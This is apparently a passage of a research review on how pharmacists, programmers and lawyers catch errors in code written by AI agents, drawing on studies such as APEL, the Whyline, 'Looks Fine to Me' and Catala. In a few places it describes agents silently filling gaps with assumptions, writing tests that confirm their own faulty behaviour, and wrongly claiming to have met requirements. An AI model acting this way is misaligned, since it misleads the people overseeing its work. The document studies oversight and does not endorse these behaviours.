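Zhong and colleagues tested APEL on 240 questions from SPIDER, a collection of English questions for which database experts had written SQL programs. They recruited 11 university students who had never used SQL and who neither had nor were studying for a computer science degree. Some may have known another programming language, so they were not necessarily all non-programmers. The students watched a 12-minute tutorial and earned a bonus for accuracy. An average of 2.5 students worked on each question, and the databases they saw had about eight records.

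These are the percentages of questions for which each method produced a correct program, by SPIDER's levels of difficulty:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extra hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex's most likely program | 78 | 65 | 43 | 36 | 59 |
| APEL with the students | 83 | 80 | 73 | 47 | 75 |
| SPIDER's database experts | 93 | 78 | 63 | 50 | 75 |
| A correct program was among the candidates | 91 | 91 | 92 | 69 | 88 |

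The students' answers raised Codex's accuracy from 59 to 75 per cent, which equalled the experts' overall accuracy. The gain was largest on the hard questions, and the experts were clearly better on the easy ones.

Zhong and colleagues reached 75 per cent by combining several students' answers with Codex's probabilities and estimates of each student's reliability. A single answer was right only 72 per cent of the time. If the pharmacist were no more reliable than that, her first "flag" would raise the probability of the second version only to about 0.52. She should do much better, because she is answering a yes-or-no question about her own work, while the students often had to choose among several tables or numbers.

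The comparison with the experts also depends on who decided which programs were correct. Two of the researchers did this by answering APEL's questions themselves, and they corrected 61 of the 240 SPIDER programs. This method may miss errors that APEL's questions cannot reveal, which would favour APEL. However, the researchers kept SPIDER's program whenever a question was ambiguous, and SPIDER's corresponding author endorsed the corrections.

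One of the experts' errors closely resembles the pharmacist's problem. The task was to list each singer's name and number of concerts, but the expert's program left out singers who had never given a concert, because it kept only those who appeared in the table of concerts. If the hospital stores blood tests in a separate table, the same kind of SQL would leave out the 12 patients who have no test in it.

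A test case also saves the pharmacist from having to know how each language treats an empty date, because the pharmacist's answer is the same for Python, SQL and Excel. Without its middle condition, the blood-test script would crash in Python. In SQL, a comparison with an empty date is neither true nor false, so an ordinary query would drop the patient without an error. Excel usually treats an empty cell as zero, which as a date is the beginning of 1900, so a formula that subtracts it from today's date would show the patient as more than a century overdue and flag her.

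### When all the candidates share the mistake

APEL can only choose among the programs it has. For 12 per cent of the questions, none of the 16 candidates was correct, so even perfect answers could not have led to a correct program. The figure of 0.3 in the blood-test calculation may therefore be too optimistic. If every version the agent wrote skipped untested patients, they would all give the same result for such a patient, and APEL would have no basis for showing her one.

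Two details of APEL's design could make this worse. APEL discards programs that don't run, so a version that crashed on an empty date might be gone before anybody learned why. It also builds its small databases from values in a sample database. If test dates are in one column and every patient in the sample has a date, a system built this way would probably never generate a patient without one.

Using only small inputs is another limitation, because some faults appear only with thousands of records. Small inputs don't always make the questions easy, either. Students complained about having to add 170,115 and 50,456, and some found the work so boring that they would not do it again.

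Some questions had no clear answer. One was how many friends Kyle has, when there might be two students called Kyle, and the students answering it wasted time guessing. The pharmacist could have a similar problem if a patient had the test at another hospital. The pharmacist would then need to answer "I can't tell from this record", which is different from "none of the above".

SQL queries of this kind only read data, so APEL can run 16 versions on an invented database without affecting anyone. To test a script that sends letters or changes prescriptions, the system would have to replace the mail server or the prescribing system with a harmless imitation, which might not behave like the original. Zhong and colleagues tested only database queries with people, and they warn against high-stakes use without a careful analysis of errors and possible harm.

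### Spreadsheets that show what nobody has tested

Around 2000, Margaret Burnett, Gregg Rothermel and their colleagues took another approach, called "What You See Is What You Test". They worked with one program, a spreadsheet, and showed its user which parts still needed testing.

Suppose a teacher has made a spreadsheet that calculates grades. When she sees a value she knows is right, she ticks the cell. The system works out which links between formulas contributed to that value and changes the color of the cell borders, from red for untested through purple to blue for fully tested. If a value is wrong, she marks it with a cross, and the system shades the cells most likely to contain the error. She can do all this without knowing any theory of testing, as long as she knows what a student's grade should be.

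Fisher, Rothermel and colleagues (2006) report in *Integrating Automated Test Generation into the WYSIWYT Spreadsheet Testing Methodology* that end users who worked with WYSIWYT tested their spreadsheets more adequately and efficiently. "Adequately" here means how much of the spreadsheet the tests exercised, not how many faults people found. They also report that coming up with test cases could still be a significant obstacle, so they added a "Help Me Test" button, which searches for input values that would exercise an untested link.

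Oregon State University's *End-User Software Engineering* briefly summarizes the results of the group's studies up to 2004. In one, 12 people had to modify a spreadsheet, and the six who had the button did much better than the six who didn't. Those with the button tried their own values first and pressed it when they ran out of ideas. In another study, people likewise debugged on their own until they could get no further, then consulted the shading of suspicious cells.

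The pharmacist might never reach that point, because her list looks right and she sees nothing to debug. A help button is useful only to someone who knows she is stuck, so the pharmacist needs the system to raise the question.

The Oregon State group compared two ways of interrupting people, one immediate and one that let them choose when to respond. It found several reasons to let people choose and none to prefer immediate interruptions. A question beside the 38 names might therefore be enough for a printed list, but a busy pharmacist could put off answering a question about letters until after the script had sent them.

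Full coverage can also be misleading. Suppose the blood-test line is one spreadsheet formula, and the pharmacist tries it on a patient tested 30 days ago and another tested 120 days ago and confirms both results. These cases cover both outcomes of the link between test date and verdict, so the border could turn blue before she has judged a patient with no blood test. If the formula handled empty dates in a separate "if", she would need a third case to turn the border blue.

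The group also studied assertions, which are statements about the values a spreadsheet cell may hold, such as that a grade must be between 0 and 100. In a controlled experiment, people whose spreadsheet contained assertions were significantly better at fixing bugs. Computer scientists had written those assertions in advance, but a follow-up study found that users would add some themselves when the system made them curious.

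An assertion could catch the 12 even if nobody had thought of them. "Every patient on the drug who is not on the list has had a test in the last 90 days" is false for each of the 12. "No patient off the list has a last test more than 90 days ago" sounds similar but is true of all of them, so it would miss them. The pharmacist would have to choose the first wording, or recognize it as the one she meant.

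These studies involved people using spreadsheets. Fisher, Rothermel and colleagues acknowledge in *Scaling a Dataflow Testing Methodology to the Multiparadigm World of Commercial Spreadsheets* that research on the method had covered only a limited set of spreadsheet features. A spreadsheet user can see every input and intermediate value, but a script would have to display its records similarly before the pharmacist could tick anything.

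### Asking why a patient is missing

Sometimes an expert notices that something is missing and wants to know why. *Designing the Whyline* (Ko and Myers, 2004) describes a tool built for this situation in Alice, a system in which people create three-dimensional animations by dragging pieces of code into place.

One participant, called Ellen in the paper, was making a Pac-Man game. Pac was supposed to shrink when the ghost touched him, but he didn't. She pressed a "why" button, opened a menu of things that had or hadn't happened, and chose "why didn't Pac resize .5?" The tool traced the program backwards and showed only the events that had prevented the change. Ellen saw that Pac had already eaten the big dot, so the ghost was no longer chasing him. The program was working correctly, and she had misread the situation.

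The Whyline can also report that something could not have happened under any circumstances. If the pharmacist asked why one patient isn't on the list, the answer "No patient without a test can appear on this list" would reveal all 12 cases, whereas "she has no test on record" would explain only that one.

Ko and Myers gave five master's students the Whyline and compared them with four students from an earlier study who had used Alice without it. Both groups had 90 minutes to build the same game. In six matching situations, the students with the Whyline found the cause of a fault 7.8 times as fast on average. They also completed about 40 per cent more of the game's six tasks.

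These groups are tiny, and the researchers improved the tool after each session, so the five participants didn't all use the same version. The first participant's version answered only "why did" questions. He wanted to ask why something hadn't happened, found he couldn't, and called the tool useless. Across the five sessions, 19 of the 24 questions were "why didn't" questions.

A later version of the Whyline worked on ordinary software written in Java. Ko and Myers (2008) report that novice programmers with the tool were twice as fast on one task as experts without it. *Finding Causes of Program Output with the Java Whyline*, also by Ko and Myers, describes a fuller experiment in which 20 trained developers investigated two real faults in a 150,000-line program. Half had the Whyline, and half had a conventional tool for pausing a program and stepping through it.

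| Fault | Solved with the Whyline | Solved with the conventional tool |
|---|---|---|
| An unwanted checkbox | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| A name missing from a list | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The second fault is more relevant. The list should have shown all the classes (units of Java code) in a project, but when two had the same name it showed only one. Most of the developers who had a tool for tracing the cause still failed to solve the problem within 30 minutes, even though they had been told that an entry was missing. They had to find the cause in unfamiliar code, while the pharmacist would only need to recognize that the result is wrong. They also hardly used "why didn't" questions, which the tool could take up to a minute to answer in a program of that size.

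Ko and Myers observe that the Whyline helped people find the faulty code but not understand what was wrong with it, because the tool has no information about what a program is supposed to do. A pharmacist would know this, but everyone in these Whyline experiments had some programming experience. *Extracting and Answering Why and Why Not Questions about Java Program* (2010) mentions a related system, Crystal, that supported "why" and "why not" questions in applications for end users, though only about commands and events.

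To ask the Whyline why a patient is missing from the list, the pharmacist also has to have that patient in mind. She may remember someone who started the drug recently, but if she doesn't, she won't know to ask.

### Leading the expert through the script's decisions

A guided walkthrough takes a person through a program's decisions one at a time, so she doesn't have to know where to start. None of the tools above quite does this. APEL chooses the questions, but they are about whole results instead of individual decisions. The Whyline follows decisions one by one, but only after its user has chosen where to begin.

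The position paper by Wang and colleagues proposes something closer to a walkthrough. They want agents to identify control points, moments when the work could proceed in different ways, and to let the user choose. To measure how well an agent does this, they suggest comparing its control points with those in an expert's demonstration. For the blood-test script, the choice of expert would affect the score. A programmer might mark the moment when the agent picks a file to read, while a pharmacist would mark the moment when it decides what an empty test date means.

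A walkthrough of the blood-test script could build its cases from the script's three conditions. For each condition, the system would show the pharmacist a patient who fails it, then add one patient who passes all three, and ask whether each belongs on the list. One of these patients would have no test, because the script has a condition that excludes such patients. This approach would remove APEL's main limitation, since the agent would not have to write a correct version of the script first.

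But this method can miss cases too. Suppose the laboratory lost a patient's sample, so her record has a test date but no result. The script has no condition about results, so the walkthrough would never include a patient like her. APEL might, if one of its candidates happened to check for results. Otherwise, the pharmacist would have to suggest the case herself, and a good walkthrough would include a prompt for her to do so.

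The wording of the questions also matters. A tired reader who is shown "never tested: not on the list" and asked to confirm it may simply agree, as the students in Boston may have done when they assumed that code did what its description said. APEL shows the possible results in random order to avoid suggesting which one the model ranks highest. A walkthrough could similarly ask for the pharmacist's verdict before showing the script's.

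Long scripts are as much of a problem for walkthroughs as for explanations and diagrams. A script with thirty conditions would need about thirty test cases, or many more if the system tested combinations of them. Cases about concrete patients should be easier to judge than the technical alternatives offered to the marketers, but the pharmacist will still tire of judging them at some point.

### Different evidence for different users

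Wang and colleagues argue that what an agent shows for checking should depend on the task and the person. For data processing, they suggest a summary of key steps. For a web page, the agent might show the page itself, so that the user can judge the design at a glance. They cite research suggesting that experienced developers like to inspect the details of code, while novices rely more on explanations and visible results.

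They are skeptical of tests as the standard form of evidence. When the agent writes both the program and the tests, the tests are no longer independent evidence, because the user has to check whether they express what she wanted. Passing tests also don't prove that the work is right. An agent that wrote the faulty blood-test line might add a test to confirm that a patient with no blood-test date is left off the list and doesn't cause a crash. The test would pass, and "all tests passed" would reassure the pharmacist about behavior she would object to.

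The same test would be useful if the agent showed her what it contained. She can judge a case such as "A patient who has never had a test is not on the list." The agent has already written the test, so displaying the case would take almost no extra work.

The paper includes no user study of its proposal and doesn't establish how much information people can take in before their judgement suffers. It also doesn't explain how an agent would identify the evidence a particular person needs, and the agent might leave out the empty test date as a technical detail. APEL's formula is less prone to this mistake because it selects cases by whether the candidates disagree about them, not by a model's prediction of what a pharmacist would find important.

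## How well programmers and less experienced users catch an agent's errors

The thesis that coded rules shift power to programmers depends on programmers being able to tell good code from bad. Unlike the pharmacist, they can at least read the line of code about the blood test. But an agent's code usually looks plausible, and they may read every line without noticing that one is wrong.

The most detailed measurement of how well users catch an agent's errors comes from *Looks Fine to Me*, in which Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues observed 36 people working with a coding agent. Six participants rated themselves as beginners in Python, 23 as intermediate and seven as advanced. Even the beginners could read and write simple scripts, so they knew more about code than the pharmacist does.

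### Seventy-one silent defects

Each participant completed six short tasks, such as compiling class registers or working out what each member of a club owed. The agent wrote its code straight into the file. Participants could read and edit the code, try it on their own examples and question the agent, and they had to make it pass a set of automatic checks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two it failed the checks, with a comment that pointed to the problem. In the remaining two it passed the checks but contained an error the researchers had planted. The instructions warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality.

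One session ended early, which left 71 tasks with a silent defect. Participants fixed 28 of them, or 39 per cent.

| Task | What the faulty code did | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Billing | ignored refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 |
| Class tags | treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 |
| Waiting list | kept a member's first-listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 |
| Equipment | kept a machine's first-listed reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 |
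| Attendance | dropped people who attended more than one class | 3 of 12 |
| Timetable | merged back-to-back classes into one | 1 of 12 |

The average could easily have been 20 or 60 per cent with other defects. The attendance task is the closest to the pharmacist's problem. The code was supposed to remove duplicate check-ins, but it tracked only which members had checked in, not which class they were attending, so anyone who went to two classes appeared on only one register. The code did not crash, and three of 12 programmers fixed the error.

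These programmers also had a task brief that set out all the requirements, and they could reopen it at any time. A reviewer of the blood-test line would lack that advantage because the pharmacist's request was incomplete.

### Checks that could not have found the fault

The billing code had to add up a member's approved charges, leave out cancelled ones and subtract refunds. The faulty version treated a refund as a cancellation and ignored it. Suppose a participant tries it on three invented members:

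| Member's record | Correct total | Faulty code's total |
|---|---|---|
| $40 charge | $40 | $40 |
| $40 charge, $25 cancelled charge | $40 | $40 |
| $40 charge, $40 refund | $0 | $40 |

The first two tests are sensible, but the faulty code passes both. The third reveals the error because correct and faulty code give different totals for it. Rerunning the example in the brief or asking the agent to check its own work might not have helped.

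Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in each of the 71 tasks:

| Stage | Tasks | What happened in the others |
|---|---|---|
| Some check beyond the compulsory ones | 65 | 6 relied on the compulsory checks alone |
| A check relevant to the requirements | 40 | 23 made only generic checks; 2 fixed the defect another way |
| Evidence that revealed the defect | 35 | 5 examined some other risk |
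| Recognition of the defect | 30 | 5 misread the evidence |
| A successful fix | 26 | 4 tried and failed |

Of the 28 fixes, 26 followed this route and two did not. In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant had not obtained any evidence of the defect. When participants had evidence, they recognized the defect 30 times out of 35. These programmers could usually interpret a wrong result, but they often failed to choose a case that would produce one.

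The results by task give only weak support to the idea that this favours domain experts. Someone who handles refunds every day might think of a customer with a refund sooner, and needs no Python to do so. But only one person in 12 fixed the timetable, even though everybody knows that two back-to-back classes are separate classes. The code used `<=` where it needed `<`, and the error showed up only if one class ended at the exact minute the next began.

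The stages also depend on the researchers' judgement of what counted as relevant. One researcher classified all the participants' messages and tests. A second independently classified about a quarter of them and agreed with the first 75 per cent of the time.

### Skill, confidence and time

The share of silent defects fixed rose with programming skill, from 16.7 per cent among beginners (about two of 12) to 39.1 per cent among intermediate programmers and 57.1 per cent among advanced programmers (about eight of 14). The trend is statistically significant (p = 0.041), but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, each with two tasks containing silent defects. Even the advanced programmers did not fix roughly four in ten of these defects, although the functions were short and had written requirements.

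People who often delegated work to AI agents were not detectably better at finding the defects than people who seldom did. If that holds more widely, a pharmacist won't become a good overseer just by using an agent every day.

The less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident. In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of three tasks, confidence averaged 4.30 when participants had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't. A hospital that asked its reviewers how sure they were about each script would therefore learn very little about which scripts were likely to contain errors.

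This overconfidence is understandable, because someone who overlooks a fault sees the same working code and passing checks as they would if there were no fault. The programmers in Kaufman and Murali's study also became more confident when poor explanations made their judgements worse.

Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, though only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough, on a five-point scale, in the task where they succeeded. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, so the figures don't show that five more minutes of checking would have been enough. Eye movements and heart measurements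 gave no reliable sign of whether someone was about to miss a defect.

People fixed 18 of 35 defects in the second round, compared with 10 of 36 in the first. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but they recognized defects more often. Between the rounds they had seen which of their first three solutions were wrong. One participant, who had thought all three were fine, said that failing one made them suspect a trap and check more thoroughly. Practice with the tasks may also explain part of the improvement. A hospital could give its reviewers the same kind of feedback if someone later found out which scripts had been wrong.

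### After a visible failure

Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the agent's code had failed the automatic checks in the task just before. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. One success seems to have been enough to make them relax.

Dissanayake and colleagues call this result suggestive rather than conclusive, because the 11 tasks came from only six people. The difference is narrowly significant when tested by participant (p = 0.046), and it remained after they adjusted for task difficulty. But participants caught about the same share of silent defects before meeting a visible failure (39 per cent) as afterwards (40 per cent). The 1 out of 11 may be the unusual figure, rather than the 12 out of 24.

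The pattern fits older research on automation, which found that people monitor a system less closely when it has been reliable. In most workplaces, an agent would produce many correct results between one visible failure and the next error, so alertness that wears off after a single success would be of little use. A programmer who approves the hospital's scripts would be just as likely to lose alertness this way as the pharmacist who reads the lists.

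### Checking an agent's record of its work

A reviewer can also check the trace, which is the agent's record of the steps it took. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. They mostly checked answers to everyday questions, so the results apply to technically minded people but don't measure the effect of programming skill.

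One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of those, the agent couldn't find the child price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed. As with the script that skipped untested patients, the agent had filled a gap without asking.

The second study compared three ways of summarizing a finished run: a flowchart of the steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a list of requirements and assumptions. People recognized wrong answers in 39 per cent of cases with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the text and 65 per cent with the list. The study used different tasks for each format, so the format may not have caused these differences. Several participants said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable, but a reasonable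 process can still go wrong at a single step.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the list with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, with links to the evidence, and the agent's assumptions appeared below. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

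People made 37 correct judgements out of 48 (77.1 per cent) with the new interface and 35 (72.9 per cent) with the ordinary trace. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, so the whole difference came from two correct answers that they rejected when using the ordinary trace.

Confidence changed more than accuracy did. These are the averages on a scale from 1 to 7:

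| Judgement | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Rejected a wrong answer | 3.54 | 4.23 |

With the ordinary trace, people were noticeably less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a correct one. With the new interface, they were equally sure of both, so low confidence was no longer a sign of a mistake. The figures for wrong answers accepted come from only 11 judgements in each column, and the true increase could be anywhere from almost nothing to very large.

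The ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand, based on the agent's account of its work, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, participants saw a green tick beside it. A tick next to "all overdue patients listed" could mislead the pharmacist in the same way. With the new interface, the average time people took to catch a wrong answer fell from 271 to 230 seconds, though this could also be due to chance.

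Participants often checked the parts they could be certain about, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere, as the pharmacist did with her 38 names.

### What developers report about their own checking

Unlike these short experiments, surveys and interviews cover real work. They can show how people check and what they find difficult, but not how many errors they miss, because people can't report errors they didn't notice.

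*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents in August and September 2026. Of the 202 who answered the question, 140 (69 per cent) agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents write. About half (51 per cent) found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible, and 55 per cent had difficulty reviewing large or multi-file changes. The sample was not meant to be representative, and the researchers removed incomplete, duplicate, rushed or suspicious responses from an initial 583 submissions.

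Besides writing code, agents ask for permission to act, such as to run a command or open a file of passwords. Of the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 64 (61 per cent) often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, compared with 65 of the other 97 (67 per cent), which is not a significant difference. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without looking closely than those who hadn't (70 per cent compared with 43 per cent). This link remained after Wu, Wermke and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so heavier use doesn't seem to explain it. A programmer might therefore read the blood-test script carefully and still grant it access to patient data it doesn't need.

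The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues described shortcuts that let them keep up. They reviewed the agent's plan instead of its code, assuming that the agent had followed the plan. They also skimmed summaries for anything odd and treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One developer argued that with good enough tests, nobody would need to look at the code at all. A developer who relied on tests this way would have missed every silent defect in the experiment, because those defects had passed their checks.

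Developers also trusted the agent most in the areas they knew least about. One said that with an unfamiliar code library, "I usually will have to trust the model." Another had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit". Dhanorkar and colleagues regard this as a sign of automation bias. The pharmacist is in a similar position, except that these developers could have learned the new language or library fairly quickly. A programmer who reviews the blood-test script similarly lacks knowledge of pharmacy.

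### Keeping control or handing over review

Some professional developers say they stay in control when they work with AI agents. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) reports on observations of 13 developers, for 45 minutes each, and a survey of 99 others, all with at least three years of professional experience. It concludes that experienced developers plan before the agent writes anything and validate what it produces, rather than "vibing", which means trusting the AI's code without reviewing it carefully. On average, the survey respondents said they changed the agent's code about half the time.

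Among the 13 developers, too, checking was less detailed when the task was unfamiliar. Nine who were working within their own expertise carefully reviewed every change. Three who were working on unfamiliar tasks let the agent direct the work and didn't necessarily read its code, although they closely watched its decisions and the program's output.

"Control" in this study describes what developers did, not how many faults they caught. Participants brought their own tasks, so there was no known set of errors to compare their work with. They also knew researchers were watching. For the survey, Huang and colleagues emailed GitHub users who were active in AI-related projects, and 6 per cent responded. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants also checked the agent's work in 65 of 71 tasks, and many of them might have said they were in control.

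Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that organizations should stop requiring people to review agents' code. He thinks this review only looks like a safeguard, because reviewers approve code that seems right and passes its tests. He also argues that it creates a queue of unreviewed code that grows as agents write faster. He would have independent agents review the code instead, but keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable.

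The experiment with 71 silent defects supports Monperrus's low opinion of human reviewers, though not all its participants were professionals. It doesn't support his claim that agents would do better, because no agent reviewed the same 71 pieces of code. Monperrus presents no new data, and part of his evidence comes from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems on which an agent succeeds if its repair passes the project's tests. Code with a silent defect also passes the tests, so a high score on such a benchmark is weak evidence that an agent would find the defect.

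He accepts that a model reviewing code may miss the same faults it introduces when writing code, and he suggests using several models and training them to flag uncertainty. That should help when one model makes a mistake that another doesn't. It may not help with the blood-test line, because the line's middle condition is ordinary good practice in Python, and three models that have learned this practice could all approve it.

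Monperrus makes another exception for changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has received. How the script should handle untested patients is one such requirement. But somebody has to recognize that the script depends on it before the script can go to a person, and both the agent and a programmer could easily mistake the script for a routine query.

A pharmacist might be better at recognizing such cases, but none of these studies varied domain expertise. Dissanayake and colleagues compared levels of Python skill and gave everyone the requirements in writing. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues recruited only employees of a technology firm, and the surveys and interviews covered only developers. The gap between beginners and advanced programmers is therefore the closest available measure of how much a programmer's training helps, and it applies to errors that contradict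 written requirements. No one has measured how often a programmer notices that the requirements themselves left something out, or whether a pharmacist working with the programmer would notice it first.

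## Cases in which domain experts and programmers share control of code

The pharmacist knows what an empty test date means and a programmer knows how the code handles it, so the obvious remedy is for them to write the script together. Lawyers and programmers have tried this when writing code that implements statutes. In a more recent case, a woman without software training ran a healthcare platform with agents doing the programmer's job.

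### Fifteen teams and one bankruptcy law

In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) asked 15 teams to turn the same piece of US bankruptcy law into a web page that gives legal advice. Five teams had one computer scientist, four had two computer scientists, and six had a computer scientist and a law student. The 19 computer scientists were students or recent graduates who had worked in industry. The six law students had some professional legal experience but had never taken a university computing course. The teams worked remotely, had up to five hours and could look things up online.

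The law was section 523(a) of the Bankruptcy Code, which lists debts that bankruptcy does not cancel. The teams received three items from the list: debts from fraud and similar offences, child support or alimony, and student loans whose repayment would not cause "undue hardship". A person may owe all three, so a correct tool has to consider each debt separately. Courts agree on this part of the law.

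Only two of the 15 tools did so, one from the six mixed teams and one from the nine teams without a law student.

The computer scientists mostly trusted their own reading of the text. Several teams thought people could escape debts from fraud by taking out a student loan. One participant said this didn't seem right but was apparently the law. Other teams believed anyone who had ever paid child support was barred from bankruptcy, so their tools never asked such a person about student loans.

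The law students said nothing false when they discussed the law directly, but they made mistakes when they passed their knowledge on to their partners. Most of them wrote an outline or drew a flowchart, and these often had gaps. One outline left out whether the tool should continue or stop after a "yes". In several teams, the law student never said what to do about people with more than one kind of debt, so the partner had to guess. The pharmacist's request had the same kind of gap.

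The task instructions may explain some of the failures. They asked for a program that predicts whether the section applies to the user's case, and it applies once the user reports a debt from fraud. One law student told his partner that after a first "yes", "the section applies and we're done." A program that stops at the first "yes" meets the instructions but gives incomplete advice to a user who also has a student loan.

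### An objection that changed nothing

One law student did notice that the tool jumped to the wrong question when a user selected student loans. He told his partner, who replied that any problem must lie in the outline. The student couldn't express the change he wanted in terms of the outline or make it in the code himself, and the team left the tool as it was.

In another team, a test produced an error. The computer scientist reran the tool with slightly different inputs, the error didn't appear, and the law student accepted that it was gone. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing, although choosing test cases requires no programming. Escher and colleagues checked the tools with invented debtors who owed more than one kind of debt.

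In the mixed team that succeeded, the law student asked how the program's files worked together and wrote his final instructions as if-then rules. His partner asked about the court cases he was reading. The successful team without a law student also argued about the law, after one partner found a source that contradicted the other's interpretation.

Working across disciplines therefore didn't prevent errors in this experiment. One success in six against one in nine is too few to show whether a law student's presence helps a little, a lot or not at all. The teams were also new to programming law and had only a few hours. Escher and colleagues compare these conditions to those of hackathons and small nonprofits, and warn against applying the results to companies with large budgets and long schedules.

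### Who made the law stricter

The teams could handle the phrase "undue hardship" in more than one way. Six of the nine teams without a law student copied it into a question for the user. Two borrowed a definition from disability law, and one ignored hardship, so its tool treated every student loan as impossible to cancel.

All six mixed teams recognized that the phrase was ambiguous. One told users to consult a lawyer, and the other five replaced the phrase with tests stricter than the ones judges apply. Many of the law students used the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people above it. One tool asked whether the user would be unable to afford food, water or basic necessities, but a court has said debtors may keep some small recreation, such as a television or a pet.

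This complicates the theory of system-level bureaucracy, which expects discretion to pass to the people who design the system. In these teams, the law students made the choice because of what they believed about computers. One said of a vague term that "we won't be able to code it." A pharmacist working with an agent could make the same mistake if she reduced "overdue" to a number of days because she thought a computer needed one.

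After the task, participants answered a survey about using their tools:

| Would you let people use your tool... | Computer scientists | Law students |
|---|---|---|
| on a website that gives the public legal advice? | 16 of 19 (84%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| to decide court cases, with clerks who have no legal training? | 15 of 19 (79%) | 0 of 6 (0%) |

These answers measure willingness to use the tool, which is only a rough guide to confidence in it. The law students' refusals don't show that they had found the errors, because they objected that court cases involve too much nuance for any such tool. Two computer scientists who had discussed the law with their partners at length also refused to let the tool decide cases.

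### Putting the statute next to the code

In the mixed teams, the computer scientists worked from the outline instead of the law. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) reports a similar arrangement in French government. Legal departments write a specification in ordinary language, and programmers turn it into code, often without looking at the statute again. When the specification is unclear, the programmers spend hours on the phone with the lawyers.

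Catala is a programming language for tax and benefit law that does away with the separate specification. A Catala file contains the statute itself, and the code for each paragraph comes directly after it. For example, US tax law lets people who sell their home exclude up to $250,000 of the profit from their taxable income, or $500,000 for some married couples. The statute gives the general limit first and the exception later. Slightly simplified, the code does the same:

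```
[text of paragraph (b)(1): the general limit]
definition gain_cap equals $250,000

[text of paragraph (b)(2)(A): some joint returns]
exception definition gain_cap
  under condition paragraph_A_applies
  consequence equals $500,000
```

A reader can compare each paragraph with a few lines of code instead of searching the whole program for the code that implements it. The language also catches conflicting definitions. If two definitions apply to the same case and neither is an exception to the other, the program stops with an error.

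Catala is less helpful when a rule is missing, because it treats a yes-or-no condition as false unless a rule makes it true. If the only rule were that a patient is overdue when her last recorded test is more than 90 days old, the 12 untested patients would count as not overdue, and Catala would report no error.

### What the lawyer does in a pair

A programmer writes the code while a lawyer watches and checks that it has the same meaning as the paragraph of the statute. Much of the lawyer's work is settling what the statute doesn't specify. To qualify for the tax exclusion, a person must have owned the home and lived in it for two years out of the last five. Catala has no built-in year, so the pair has to decide how many days two years are (730, according to a regulation). They also have to establish whether the periods of ownership and residence must overlap (they need not). The pair can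 then run test cases and see a log of which part of the statute determined each step.

This process can raise questions that the expert would not have asked herself. Communications of the ACM describes how Jonathan Protzenko, one of Catala's creators, spent hours debating a fine point of the text with Sarah Lawsky, who teaches it every year and told him she had thought she knew it well. A programmer who asked the pharmacist what to do when the test date is empty would have exposed the fault in the blood-test script before it ran.

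But it's slow. Four two-hour sessions covered about 15 per cent of the section on home sales. That much time may be worthwhile for a tax that millions of people pay, but not for a list that a pharmacist needs this afternoon. Catala's guide recommends the language to organizations that run public services such as taxes or benefits, and suggests other tools for simpler jobs.

In such a pair, the lawyer can notice an error and immediately explain it to the programmer while both are looking at the statute and the code. The programmer still makes the change. In Panthéon-Sorbonne's *Interview with Denis Merigoux and Liane Huttner on the CATALA project*, Huttner, the lawyer who developed Catala's vocabulary, says the team wanted people to be able to use the language without formal training in programming. Merigoux and colleagues, however, don't expect lawyers to write Catala code by themselves.

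### Can lawyers read it?

The direct evidence comes from one session with 18 law graduates in Paris, none of whom had ever programmed. They heard a presentation about the project and a briefing on the first paragraph of the home-sale law, then had ten minutes to read the code. They answered five questions, discussed the code with Catala's creators for 15 minutes and answered the questions again. After the discussion, more of them said they understood the code and could link it to the law.

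The last question was whether the students could certify that the code did exactly what the law says. It didn't, because the researchers had replaced a "less than or equal" sign with "greater than or equal". Seven students answered yes after the discussion, and five of them had not spotted the error. Merigoux and colleagues call this very encouraging for people with two hours' introduction. The paper gives no figure for the other 11 students, and it's unclear why the two who had seen the error still answered yes. The researchers themselves sorted the free-text answers into positive, negative and mixed.

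They acknowledge that the study was not rigorous. It was also a hard test in one way, because French students were reading American tax law. A lawyer who knows a statute well may do better.

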